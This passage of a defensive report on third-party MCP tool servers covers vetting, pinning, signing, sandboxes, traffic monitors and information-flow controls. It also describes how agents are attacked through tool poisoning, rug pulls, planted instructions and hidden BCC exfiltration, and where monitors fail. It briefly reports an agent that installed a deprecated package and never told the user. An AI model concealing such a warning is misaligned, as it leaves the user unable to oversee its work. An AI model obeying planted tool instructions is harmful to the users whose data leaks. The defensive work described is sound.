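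The evidence supports vetting as a defence against copied malware and obvious prompt injection. Copied attacks are easier to find, so their large number among known attacks doesn't show that most attacks are careless. A provider that targets a few customers, or waits until after the review to attack, has a much better chance of passing.

### What should a deployer ask a provider?

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, released version 1.0 of *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers* in November 2025. The guide is for deployers and covers how to find servers safely, how to control their access and how an organisation should approve them. It emphasises giving each server as little access as possible and keeping a person involved. The NSA's paper also warns about servers that gain capabilities after approval.

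Anthropic advises users to connect only to developers they trust, to check the permissions a server requests and to watch for unexpected changes in its tools. This advice is sensible, but users must still work out which developers deserve trust. Providers' own descriptions are weak evidence. Pandey and colleagues found that 59% of the skills that declared which tools they use understated what their files could do, though these skills were not necessarily malicious.

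A hostile provider can lie, so a deployer should ask for answers it can check, for example with the company whose service the tool uses. Useful questions include:

1. **Does the company whose service this tool uses recognise you as its provider?** Postmark could have told users that it had not published `postmark-mcp`.
2. **Can we inspect the exact code that will run?** If the server is remote, the deployer should assume that the provider can read and keep everything it receives.
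3. **Does the server load code or instructions from elsewhere while it runs?** If so, a review of the package covers only part of what the agent will use.
4. **Who can publish updates, and how do you protect their credentials?** Attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of LiteLLM.
5. **Which other companies host the server or store our access tokens?** The flaw at Smithery and the break-in at Drift each put many customers at risk at once.
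6. **What is the narrowest access the tool can work with?** In the GitHub demonstration, access to a single repository would have prevented the leak of private projects.
7. **How quickly will you tell us about a break-in or a change to a tool?** Drift's customers needed to replace stolen passwords and keys that Salesloft could not cancel for them.

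## Do pinning, signing and renewed approval stop later changes?

A review covers a server as it was on the day of the review. After the office manager approves the email package and the accounting server, four things can still change: the email package's own code, the packages it depends on, the tool definitions either server supplies, and the programs the accounting company runs on its own machines. Pinning, signing and renewed approval each cover only some of these.

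| What can change | Pinning the server's version | Locking its dependencies | Fingerprinting its definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local server's own code | Yes | No | No |
| The packages beneath it | Not by itself | Yes | No |
| Tool definitions | Not reliably | No | Yes |
| What a remote provider runs | No | No | No |

Pinning a local server doesn't reliably keep its tool definitions from changing, because the code may contain more than one set, as the Deadbugz server's did, or download them while it runs.

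### Hashes and lock files

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash when a modern hashing method is used. A deployer who records the hash of an inspected file can therefore check whether a later download is identical.

Pinning to a version label gives less certainty than pinning to a commit, because whoever controls a GitHub repository can move the label to different code. Attackers did this with Trivy's add-on. Pinning to a commit avoids the problem because Git, which programmers use to track changes, identifies each commit (a saved state of the project) by a hash.

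A lock file extends this to the packages the server depends on. It lists the exact version of each package, including indirect dependencies, and often the hash of each file. An installer that uses these hashes rejects any file that doesn't match.

Without a lock file, the installer usually picks the newest versions that fit the ranges the developer declared. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* warns that even a narrow range such as `~1.2.3`, which accepts only small fixes to version 1.2.3, would have admitted the malicious releases it covers, because the attackers had published them as small fixes.

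### Corelight's test

Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reported how often this happens on a working machine, an administrator's workstation in the lab of the network security company Corelight. James Lagermann, a director at the company, examined the workstation. Its AI assistants started their MCP servers with the launcher uvx, and every configuration entry named an exact version or commit.

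One server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although its configuration and version number never changed. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed versions, including the cryptography library, the library that handles login tokens and the MCP development kit. One community server had a lock file with hashes, but uvx did not use it and selected about 60 packages from PyPI again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment.

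Corelight did not report any of the new packages as malicious, but a malicious one would have had a lot of access. In one week, this workstation's servers connected more than 1,600 times to the company's firewall and ten other management systems.

The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, usually from a cached copy without fetching anything, and uvx built a new environment about once every two days. If attackers hijacked a dependency of such a server for two and a half hours, about as long as PyPI says the malicious LiteLLM releases were available, the chance of a rebuild during that period would be about 2.5/48, or 5%. Among 100 such workstations that rebuild at different times, about five would install the malicious release and could keep running it from the cache after PyPI had removed it.

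Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them (66%), the recommended installation method fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or container image build. Fetching at every launch is the riskiest of these, but Zorz doesn't give a separate count for it. Lagermann added that every administrator he had talked to used at least one such server, but he didn't say how many he had talked to.

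Kraishan found a much lower figure for the official registry, where about 2.8% of scanned servers had an unpinned dependency after correction for false alarms. The two figures measure different things because Kraishan's scanner mainly looked for declarations that put no limit on the version. A server that declared a version range could therefore pass, and the scanner didn't test what a launcher would install.

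Corelight then froze five servers. It pinned each to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, launched the installed copy directly instead of through uvx, and switched off update checks. Over the next two weeks the assistants started the five servers 457 times, and each server's list of installed packages stayed the same, as expected, since nothing was left that could replace them. The test shows that ordinary administrators' tools keep working when frozen this way, at least for two weeks. It doesn't rule out a frozen server downloading code while it runs, because a list of installed packages wouldn't reveal that.

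### What a frozen server misses

Freezing a server's packages blocks security fixes along with attacks. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of those packages mattered for security.

Pinning can keep fixes out of the server's own code too. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) describes a flaw in the reference MCP server for Git. Users can restrict that server to one repository, but before version 2026.10.28 a file inside the repository could let the server act outside it. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version would still have the flaw.

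Lagermann recommends updating when a server's maintainers advise it. The servers he maintains are checked for vulnerabilities every night and, if one turns up, updated the next morning. A nightly check only helps if someone has recorded the flaw and fixed it. Zorz reported that the security firm Glow found four high-severity flaws in old reference servers archived in May 2025. None has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue that most vulnerability scanners rely on, and none will be fixed. One of them lets a prompt injection run any command if the agent has permission to browse the web. Glow had seen no attacks using these flaws, but from July 2025 onward it counted over 17.3 million npm downloads of abandoned packages. Deployers can only remedy this by switching to a different server.

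Stacklok recommends both pinning dependencies and keeping servers up to date. A deployer can do both by updating deliberately after a short wait, instead of whenever a launcher rebuilds. Waiting a week would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases, which PyPI removed within hours, but not `postmark-mcp`, where the public warning came after about nine days. Urgent security fixes shouldn't wait, so someone has to read the release notes to spot them.

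### When the host doesn't check the pin

A pin also works only if the host enforces it. In September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* described a flaw in how four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) installed marketplace plugins. The marketplace reviews a plugin at one commit and records that commit's hash. The agents requested the recorded commit but never checked that they had received it.

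An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit this by giving a branch the same name as the hash. Git could then deliver the attacker's branch instead of the reviewed commit. With automatic updates on, the user didn't have to click anything. GitHub rejects such branch names, so the attack required a repository hosted elsewhere. However, Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw that GitHub's restriction didn't stop.

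*Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex had fixed the flaw by 21 September, but Copilot had not. Gemini CLI was discontinued and would not get a fix. AIR Security, which sells its own plugin marketplace, calls this the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. That claim is hard to reconcile with the flaw at Smithery a year earlier, but the company is right that a marketplace can't enforce a pin that the agent resolves on the user's machine.

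### Fingerprinting tool definitions

A host can apply the same idea to the text that the model reads. When the user approves a tool, the host stores a hash of its name, description and input format. Each time the host fetches the tool list, it recalculates the hashes. If one has changed, the host withholds the new definition from the model, shows the user what changed and asks for approval.

Fingerprinting would have caught the Deadbugz server's switch, which is why Fogel recommends it. But fingerprinting only the tools would have missed part of the attack, because the server's prompts changed too. A host has to fingerprint all the fixed content a server supplies, including prompts and general instructions. It can't fingerprint results, because those are supposed to vary.

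Kraishan suggests that hosts also record each remote server's address at first use and warn the user if it changes. That would flag moves like the 370 in the official registry, but the warning wouldn't show whether a move was routine or a takeover.

### ETDI: signed and versioned definitions

A fingerprint detects a change but can't show who made it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed an extension to MCP that adds a digital signature. It works as follows:

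1. The provider creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to hosts.
2. The provider writes a definition that includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs, and signs all of it with the private key.
3. The host uses the public key to check the signature. If the signature is missing or invalid, the host can hide the tool, warn the user or block it.
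4. The user approves the tool. The host stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the definition.
5. If a newer version appears later, the host asks for approval again. It also asks if the version number is the same but the hash is different, and records this as tampering. For an older version, the deployer's policy decides.

A variant adds an identity service, which vouches for providers and can withdraw its approval if one is compromised.

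A signature on a tool definition proves that someone with the private key signed that exact text and that it hasn't changed since. This helps against impostors. For instance, someone who bought a provider's expired domain couldn't sign definitions as the old provider. But a signature proves nothing about the signer's intentions. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have signed every version, including the one that copied users' mail.

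The protection a signature gives also depends on where the provider keeps its signing key. The attackers who stole LiteLLM's publishing token could not have signed their releases with a key stored on a separate device. If the key had been in the same build environment as the token, they could have taken both.

Bhatt and colleagues write that ETDI effectively mitigates tool poisoning, but they use "tool poisoning" mainly to mean a tool that imitates a trusted one. If a provider signed a poisoned definition under its own name, the definition would pass the signature check, and the user would have to spot the malicious instructions in it.

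Hashing and signing a tool's definition can miss a change to the tool's code, as the ETDI paper's own example of a rug pull shows. In the example, a user approves a wallpaper tool to change the desktop background. Its provider later alters the code so that it also uploads financial documents, but still labels the tool version 1.0. If the definition stays the same, so do its hash and signature. ETDI lets a definition include a hash of the formal description of the service behind it, but the provider can add secret uploads without changing that description.

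Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that the design is feasible. They did not report how many attacks it stops, and they list adoption by providers and hosts as an open problem. More than a year later, Kraishan found that signing was still largely absent from the MCP ecosystem.

### What ChatGPT and Claude do when a tool changes

By late 2026, OpenAI had introduced a form of definition pinning without signatures. Its rules differ between company workspaces and the public directory, and Anthropic's directory follows a third approach:

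| Where the user connects | When a provider changes a definition | Who approves the change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT company workspace | The approved version stays in use | The company's administrator |
| ChatGPT public directory | The published version stays in use | OpenAI's automated checks |
| Claude's directory | Claude gets the new version at the next connection | Nobody has to |

In company workspaces, ChatGPT keeps what OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* calls a "frozen" snapshot of the approved tools. When an administrator refreshes the list, ChatGPT shows changes to existing tools beside the old text and leaves new tools switched off. It doesn't notify administrators when a server changes, so they may find out only when calls fail because the server no longer matches the snapshot.

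For public plugins, OpenAI used to require a new submission for any change to a tool's description. One developer waited about two weeks for approval, according to *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Under its current *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI regularly fetches each server's definitions and releases changed ones as soon as they pass automated checks. This is faster for developers, but users now depend on those checks to detect a poisoned definition. Moving a plugin to a different hostname requires a new review, which prevents silent redirection but doesn't stop an attacker from buying the plugin's domain if it expires.

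According to Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing*, developers can add, change or remove tools without resubmitting them, and Anthropic schedules no further review. This lets developers fix mistakes the same day, but it also lets a hostile developer get a server listed and then change its tool definitions.

### Changes behind the same interface

Even the snapshot in ChatGPT covers only the tool's definition. OpenAI keeps no copy of the server's code, and every tool call goes to the provider's live server. The provider can change that server at any time without a new scan, as long as it still accepts the same inputs.

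The accounting company in the invoice example could start keeping a copy of every request or selling its customers' names. The host would send the same calls and receive the same results as before. A host can check only the messages it exchanges with a server, so it can't distinguish an honest server from a dishonest one that sends identical messages.

If the server began to falsify results, the messages would differ, but a fingerprint of the tool's definition would still match.

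### Will users read another approval request?

Renewed approval depends on somebody reading each request, and there could be many. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked connectors for six weeks and counted, on average, one change every nine minutes across the two products, or about 6,700 in total. If these were spread evenly over 1,000 connectors, a person who used ten of them would face about 11 requests a week. The real number depends on which connectors a person uses, and PromptArmor benefits from a high count because it offers to track such changes for companies.

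Nearly all of those requests would concern harmless changes, which teaches people to click "approve". Nine of the 20 participants Song and colleagues interviewed had stopped examining warnings after the first few uses. Companies also object to prompts. In *Custom Internal App (MCP Server) Started Requesting Permission*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that new requests to approve read-only calls were too disruptive for a client's staff and asked how to stop them. For eligible apps and accounts, OpenAI offers a setting that allows all actions.

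This evidence is thin because it comes from a few interviews and one customer's complaint. Both concern warnings or tool calls in general, not changes to tool definitions. Bhatt and colleagues cite research on Android permissions to support clear requests with little friction, but they didn't test their own requests.

A host can't safely reduce approval requests by asking only when a tool gains new permissions or inputs, because tool poisoning is a change of wording, and one added sentence can be enough. Passing the warning to the agent instead of the user isn't safe either. In one session that Glow reviewed, an agent looked up a package, received a notice that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and never told the user.

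When one administrator reviews each change for a whole company, as in ChatGPT's workspaces, they can reasonably spend ten minutes on a request that hundreds of employees would each dismiss in a second. The office manager has no administrator and would have to judge the request alone.

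## Does isolation contain a provider that turns hostile?

Vetting and pinning work only if somebody spots a bad provider or a bad change, while isolation limits the damage when nobody does. A deployer can restrict what a server's program may access, where its traffic may go, what its credentials allow, and what the agent may do with the server's data.

The first two restrictions work only on local servers, such as the office manager's email package. With the accounting company's remote server, the manager can limit only the server's credentials and the agent's use of its data.

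### Sandboxes for local servers

In a sandbox, the operating system blocks a program from anything outside set limits. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine. The server should be able to write only to named folders and contact only listed network addresses, with caps on processor, memory and disk use. The email package could use its own folder and contact the mail service's address, but could not open the manager's tax folder.

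Several companies offer sandboxes of this kind. Anthropic's, released as open source in October 2025, uses restrictions built into macOS and Linux and sends network traffic through a proxy that permits only listed domains. It can confine local MCP servers as well as a coding agent's own commands. Docker's MCP Toolkit runs each local server in a separate container, which can't read the computer's files unless the user shares a folder. Microsoft's Wassette runs tools in WebAssembly, a format for programs that start with no access to files or the network. Developers have to build their tools in that format, so Wassette can't run an existing server unchanged.

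A list of permitted addresses would probably have stopped MIOU's fake crypto tools from downloading their payload. A sandbox that confines a server to its own folder also protects other servers' keys, which may be stored elsewhere in a file that any program can read. In April 2025, Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* described one such file, a Claude Desktop configuration file on macOS that any user on the computer could also read.

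Sandboxes fail most easily when they are misconfigured. *MCP-38* describes a compromised server that writes a script to a shared folder on the host machine and then runs it there. A server with access to Docker's control channel can start a second container with access to the host's whole disk. The deployer should therefore set the sandbox's limits itself instead of copying the provider's launch command. A sandbox can also have flaws, and it doesn't block malicious instructions in tool definitions or results.

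Good measurements of how many tasks a sandbox breaks are hard to find. Much of the effort is probably in the setup, because somebody has to work out which folders and network addresses each server needs. The limits have to be loose enough for the tool to work but tight enough to give useful protection.

### ShieldNet: looking for attacks in network traffic

A server can also do harm within its limits. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldNet*, first published in April and revised in December, studied tools that work normally but also run hidden malicious code. Since the definitions and results stay the same, the team looked for signs of the attack in the network traffic:

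1. The team collected 139 real MCP servers with 1,226 tools. A coding agent inserted 29 kinds of attack into their code, including network scanning, data theft and contact with an attacker's machine.
2. Another agent called the tools with ordinary requests while the team recorded the traffic. After discarding attacks that had not run, the team had 24,756 malicious cases and 1,224 harmless ones.
3. ShieldNet's proxy decrypted the web traffic, and a program turned all the traffic into a list of events, such as a request to a particular address.
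4. A small language model classified each list. The team trained it on 30 servers and tested it on the other 109.

In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious tools caught and the share of harmless tools cleared. Flagging every tool, or none, would score 50%.

| Detector | What it examines | Harmless tools flagged | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
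| Cisco MCP Scanner | Tool metadata | 0.9% | 50.2% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Calls and results | 1.2% | 50.1% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Network traffic | 28.4% | 76.2% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Network traffic | 26.5% | 78.0% | 60.4% |
| ShieldNet | Network traffic | 2.2% | 98.7% | 21.4% |

ShieldNet caught about 99.6% of the malicious tools. It also did well on three kinds of attack left out of its training data. The large general models raised many false alarms because they misclassified routine messages between containers as an attacker scanning the network.

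These results would look less impressive in an ordinary office, because about 95% of the test cases were malicious, whereas nearly all real tool calls are harmless. ShieldNet flagged 0.8% of harmless calls, so an office with 1,000 calls a day would get about eight false alarms. In live monitoring the rate was 2.9%, which would mean about 29.

The live version also raised its alarm an average of 5.8 seconds after the attack had finished, when any stolen data would already be gone. Checking shorter stretches of traffic cut the delay to 0.4 seconds but raised the false-alarm rate to 16.5%. ShieldNet only detects attacks, and Yuan and colleagues leave blocking them to future work.

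The inserted attacks ran on every call, so the test doesn't show whether ShieldNet would catch a server that waits before attacking, as the Deadbugz server did. ShieldNet can't detect what a remote provider does on its own machines, or local damage such as deleted files. The team ran ShieldNet on a professional graphics card with 48 GB of memory, which the manager's laptop is unlikely to have.

### Gateways

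A gateway is a program that sits between the agent and its servers and checks each call. According to Model Context Protocol, remote MCP requests have carried the tool's name in a header since July 2026, so a gateway can block calls to `send_email` without reading the rest of the message. It still has to read the call's contents to check who will receive the email.

Microsoft recommends a gateway that rejects every call without a valid token for the server being called, according to Dhamsania. Such a gateway can make up for a provider's carelessness. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that none of the servers hosted by Smithery accepted callers without a login, because Smithery's gateway requires one for all of them. Among servers hosted elsewhere, 35% did, though that was only seven servers. But a shared gateway is also a single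 point of failure, just as the flaw in Smithery's build system showed shared hosting to be.

A user waiting for a language model won't notice the time it takes to check tool calls. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), copying a file through an MCP server took about 2.3 milliseconds without any checks. A simple list of permitted actions added at most 0.1 milliseconds, and the slowest system tested took about 10 milliseconds in total.

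### What MCP requires of credentials

A narrow credential limits what a hostile provider can do with an account, and a short-lived one limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. MCP's rules on both have changed with nearly every version. The table draws on Dhamsania's timeline and the change lists that Model Context Protocol publishes:

| Version | Main change for credentials |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization framework |
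| March 2025 | A framework based on the OAuth 2.1 standard |
| June 2025 | Clients must state which server a token is for |
| November 2025 | Clients can request further permissions step by step |
| July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer of a login response if it names one, and must not reuse credentials with a different login service |

None of these versions requires narrow, short-lived tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends that clients request only the permissions they need, and its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens. The specification also advises against using this authorization framework for local servers, which should take their credentials from the environment they start in. In practice, these credentials are often long-lived keys, like the one the email package might hold.

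A credential stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its life left. That is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and six months for a key that its owner replaces once a year.

### How many servers follow the rules?

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote servers. Of these, 40.6% offered their tools without any authentication, 29% used fixed tokens or keys, and 30.5% used OAuth. Most of the open servers that the team sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system.

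The team tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each one implemented it, 325 in total. In one common kind of flaw, the login service lets anyone register an application and choose where the service sends login codes. An attacker can register an application, send the user a login link, and receive the code if the user approves.

The 119 servers are a small part of the 2,428 that used OAuth, and the team chose them partly because they let applications register automatically. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of them, but the rate among all OAuth servers could be much lower. The July 2026 version of MCP has since deprecated the feature.

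Most of these flaws endanger the users of an honest provider. They matter less if the provider itself is hostile, because the user has already logged in and granted it access. Limiting that access helps in this case. If the accounting company's token can read invoices but not change payment details, an attacker who takes over the company's server can't use that token to change them.

A short token lifetime helps less against a hostile provider, which can often renew its access for as long as the user stays connected. Of the 119 servers, 81 (68%) also obtained access to another company's service on the user's behalf. Salesloft Drift held tokens for this kind of access. A deployer can limit the damage by granting each provider the narrowest access the other service offers and revoking it when the work is done.

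*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that many servers require authorization once and then store the result without tying it to the agent that requested access. A different agent can then use the same access.

### MAP: when the credential is too broad

An MCP server that connects to a database often has a password that lets it change records, even if its tools should only read them. *MAP* (2026) describes a way to limit such a server without changing its code. The deployer sets a ceiling, such as read-only, for each server. Software on the host machine inspects the commands each server sends to its database and blocks any that exceed the ceiling.

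The evaluation covered 123 working MCP servers. The system enforced every combination of ceiling and command tested, and the database's own logs showed that no blocked command had arrived. A read-only ceiling would stop a hostile server from deleting the customer list, but not from reading it and sending it elsewhere.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control limits what an agent may do with data according to where the data came from. Microsoft explains it as attaching labels to data and carrying them over to anything the agent derives from that data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two common labels, which show whether the data is trusted and whether it is secret. An invoice could be both untrusted, because a customer wrote part of it, and secret. A rule could then forbid the agent to send it to an address taken from an untrusted note.

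CaMeL is an agent design that applies this idea:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool definitions, then writes a short program of tool calls. It does this before any tool has returned a result.
2. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted results and extracts values from them, such as the bookkeeper's address.
3. The software that runs the program records where each value came from.
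4. Before each tool call, it checks those sources against the deployer's rules and blocks the call if they break one.

An instruction planted in a result therefore can't add a new step to the program. It can still influence a value, such as an address, so the last two steps are necessary.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, which also labels data and can hide untrusted text from the planning model. But FIDES lets that model choose its next step as the task proceeds. The paper reported "a modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection in simulated banking, email, travel and Slack tasks. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in the company's Agent Framework.

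*Progent* (2025) sets rules for which tools an agent may call and with which inputs, which is simpler than tracking data through the whole task. In the AgentDojo test, general rules allowed common read-only tools, and a language model wrote extra rules for each task. For the invoice, such a rule could allow `send_email` only to the bookkeeper.

### What later tests found

*SecureClaw* (2026) compared CaMeL and Progent on the same AgentDojo tasks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (29.9%). With Progent, 24 attacks (3.8%) succeeded and the agent completed 59 tasks (60.8%). The researchers had to adapt both systems to the test and were comparing them with their own system. They gave no completion rate for an undefended agent alongside these figures, so the defences may not have caused all the failures to complete tasks.

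Part of CaMeL's difficulty is that its planning model has to write the program that processes a tool's output before knowing what that output looks like. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the tools needed fuller descriptions, including the exact format of their results, before the agent could complete a reasonable share of its tasks. Someone can write these descriptions once for each tool, but for a third-party tool they have to check the provider's documentation or work without it.

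CaMeL's protection depends on the rules in its last step. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found that with the rules on, it blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model.

The rules also have to be strict enough to stop attacks that plant misleading data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested such attacks, and CaMeL's normal rules let 23.1% of them succeed. CaMeL's stricter mode stopped them all by also tracking indirect influence, as when untrusted text decides which of two trusted addresses the agent uses. Ordinary planted instructions almost never worked in this test, even without a defence, because the model, GPT-5.2, resisted them.

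In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent lowered the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The evaluation included just one such attack design, so a persistent attacker might do better.

Both approaches did badly with an agent that writes free-form system commands. In *INFUSE* (2026), neither clearly reduced attacks, and Progent cut the agent's task success by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The researchers tested their own adaptations of the two approaches and warn that the results may not apply to other versions. Still, a rule is easier to write for a tool called `send_email` than for a command line that can do almost anything.

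The approaches also differ in how many tokens they use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested versions for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The version based on CaMeL added 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent used, while the one based on FIDES added 29.6 times as many because it called the planning model again at every step.

AgentDojo's attacks arrive in tool results, which CaMeL keeps away from its planning model. But that model has to read the tool definitions to write its program, and a hostile provider writes those too, so a poisoned definition could change the plan itself. CaMeL's rules on each tool call might still block the harmful step, but the AgentDojo results don't show how often.

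### An email with one recipient too many

Suppose the manager's email package is hostile in the same way as `postmark-mcp`, and the manager has sandboxed it so it can contact only the mail service.

1. The model writes a call to send the invoice to the bookkeeper. The host checks the address, which is correct.
2. The package adds the attacker's address as a hidden copy.
3. The package connects to the mail service. The sandbox allows this, because the tool couldn't send email otherwise.
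4. The mail service delivers the invoice to both people.

The sandbox can't distinguish the intended recipient from the added one, because both are in the same encrypted message to a permitted network address. ShieldNet would probably miss the theft too, because the package contacts no unusual address. Checking the model's call wouldn't catch it either, because the package adds the recipient after the call is made.

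The company could instead run its own mail relay, a server that passes on outgoing messages. The relay would compare each message's full list of recipients, including anyone on BCC, with the recipients in the call the host approved. If they didn't match, it would hold the message.

This works only if all mail has to pass through the relay. The sandbox must let the package contact only the relay, and the relay must hold the password for the mail service. If the package had that password and could reach the service directly, it could bypass the relay.

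A different rule is necessary if a planted instruction deceives the model. The wrong address is then in the call itself, so the call and the message match. A list of known contacts can catch this:

| Control | The package adds a recipient | The model writes the wrong recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows only the mail service | Misses it | Misses it |
| Contact list checked on the model's call | Misses it | Stops it if the address is unknown |
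| Relay that compares the message with the call | Stops it | Misses it |
| Relay that also checks a contact list | Stops it | Stops it if the address is unknown |

Payment tests show the weaknesses of such lists. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written policies into automatic checks on tool calls. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack success rate fell to zero, from 46.5% with one model and 44.1% with another. But the benchmark did not count payments that planted instructions had diverted to payees the user already knew. An attacker who is one of the manager's customers could exploit the same gap.

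The list can also block legitimate work. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a list of known payees stopped a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The test was so small that this one blocked payment cut the share of completed tasks from 100% to 80%. The list also blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, though no attack had succeeded without the list.

If the email tool were remote, the provider would send the mail from its own machines, bypassing the relay. The manager could use such a tool to draft messages, then send them through the company's own mail server.

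### Attacks that existing defences don't cover

In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) asked which part of an MCP system is best placed to stop each of 49 attacks. They then checked 13 existing defences, mostly scanners, monitors and gateways, against the same attacks. Nearly all covered tool poisoning. Only one covered an attacker who intercepts messages between the host and a server, and none covered attacks that redirect an agent's sequence of tool calls or poison messages between agents.

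The researchers concluded that developers tend to put defences where tools are easiest to inspect, and that the host, the network connection and the supply chain get too little protection. The evidence is weaker for the supply chain than for the other two, because the researchers credit several products with covering most registry attacks. They also judged each defence by its design rather than testing it, so a scanner counts as covering tool poisoning even if it misses many poisoned definitions. The real gaps are therefore probably larger than they reported.

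Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, goes further, arguing that a control in one layer of an agent system can't detect an attack in another. That is a good reason not to rely on a single scanner. But a control can sometimes contain an attack without detecting it. The relay with a contact list would hold an email to an unknown address whether the address came from the package's code, a poisoned definition or a mistake.

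### Does strict isolation make connected tools useless?

People connect tools to an agent so that it can take information from one and use it in another, and isolation restricts this. An agent that completes 30% of its tasks may be very secure, but few companies would pay for it. Crude rules can also block harmless work. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, two systems that stopped agents from leaking a sensitive file also blocked them from sending an unrelated note after reading the file. Users who meet such refusals may switch the protection off.

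A deployer can avoid much of this burden by putting the strictest limits on actions that let data out. The manager's agent could read invoices, search the customer list and draft messages freely, and stop to ask only before sending anything to a new address. If the manager sends 40 emails a week and 5% go to new addresses, the agent would ask twice a week. The manager is more likely to read two questions about specific recipients than dozens of requests to approve ordinary calls.

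This reply works well for agents with a fixed job, because the deployer can list the few actions that matter. The *INFUSE* results suggest it is weaker for a coding agent that needs the command line. For that kind of agent, it makes more sense to confine the whole agent by giving it a copy of the project and no valuable credentials, and by having a person review its changes before they reach anything important. The agent can then work freely inside the sandbox, though it can't do jobs that need live accounts.

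Isolation can't protect data from a provider that needs it for its work. Neither a narrowly scoped token nor a rule in the host can stop an accounting company from copying the invoices it handles.
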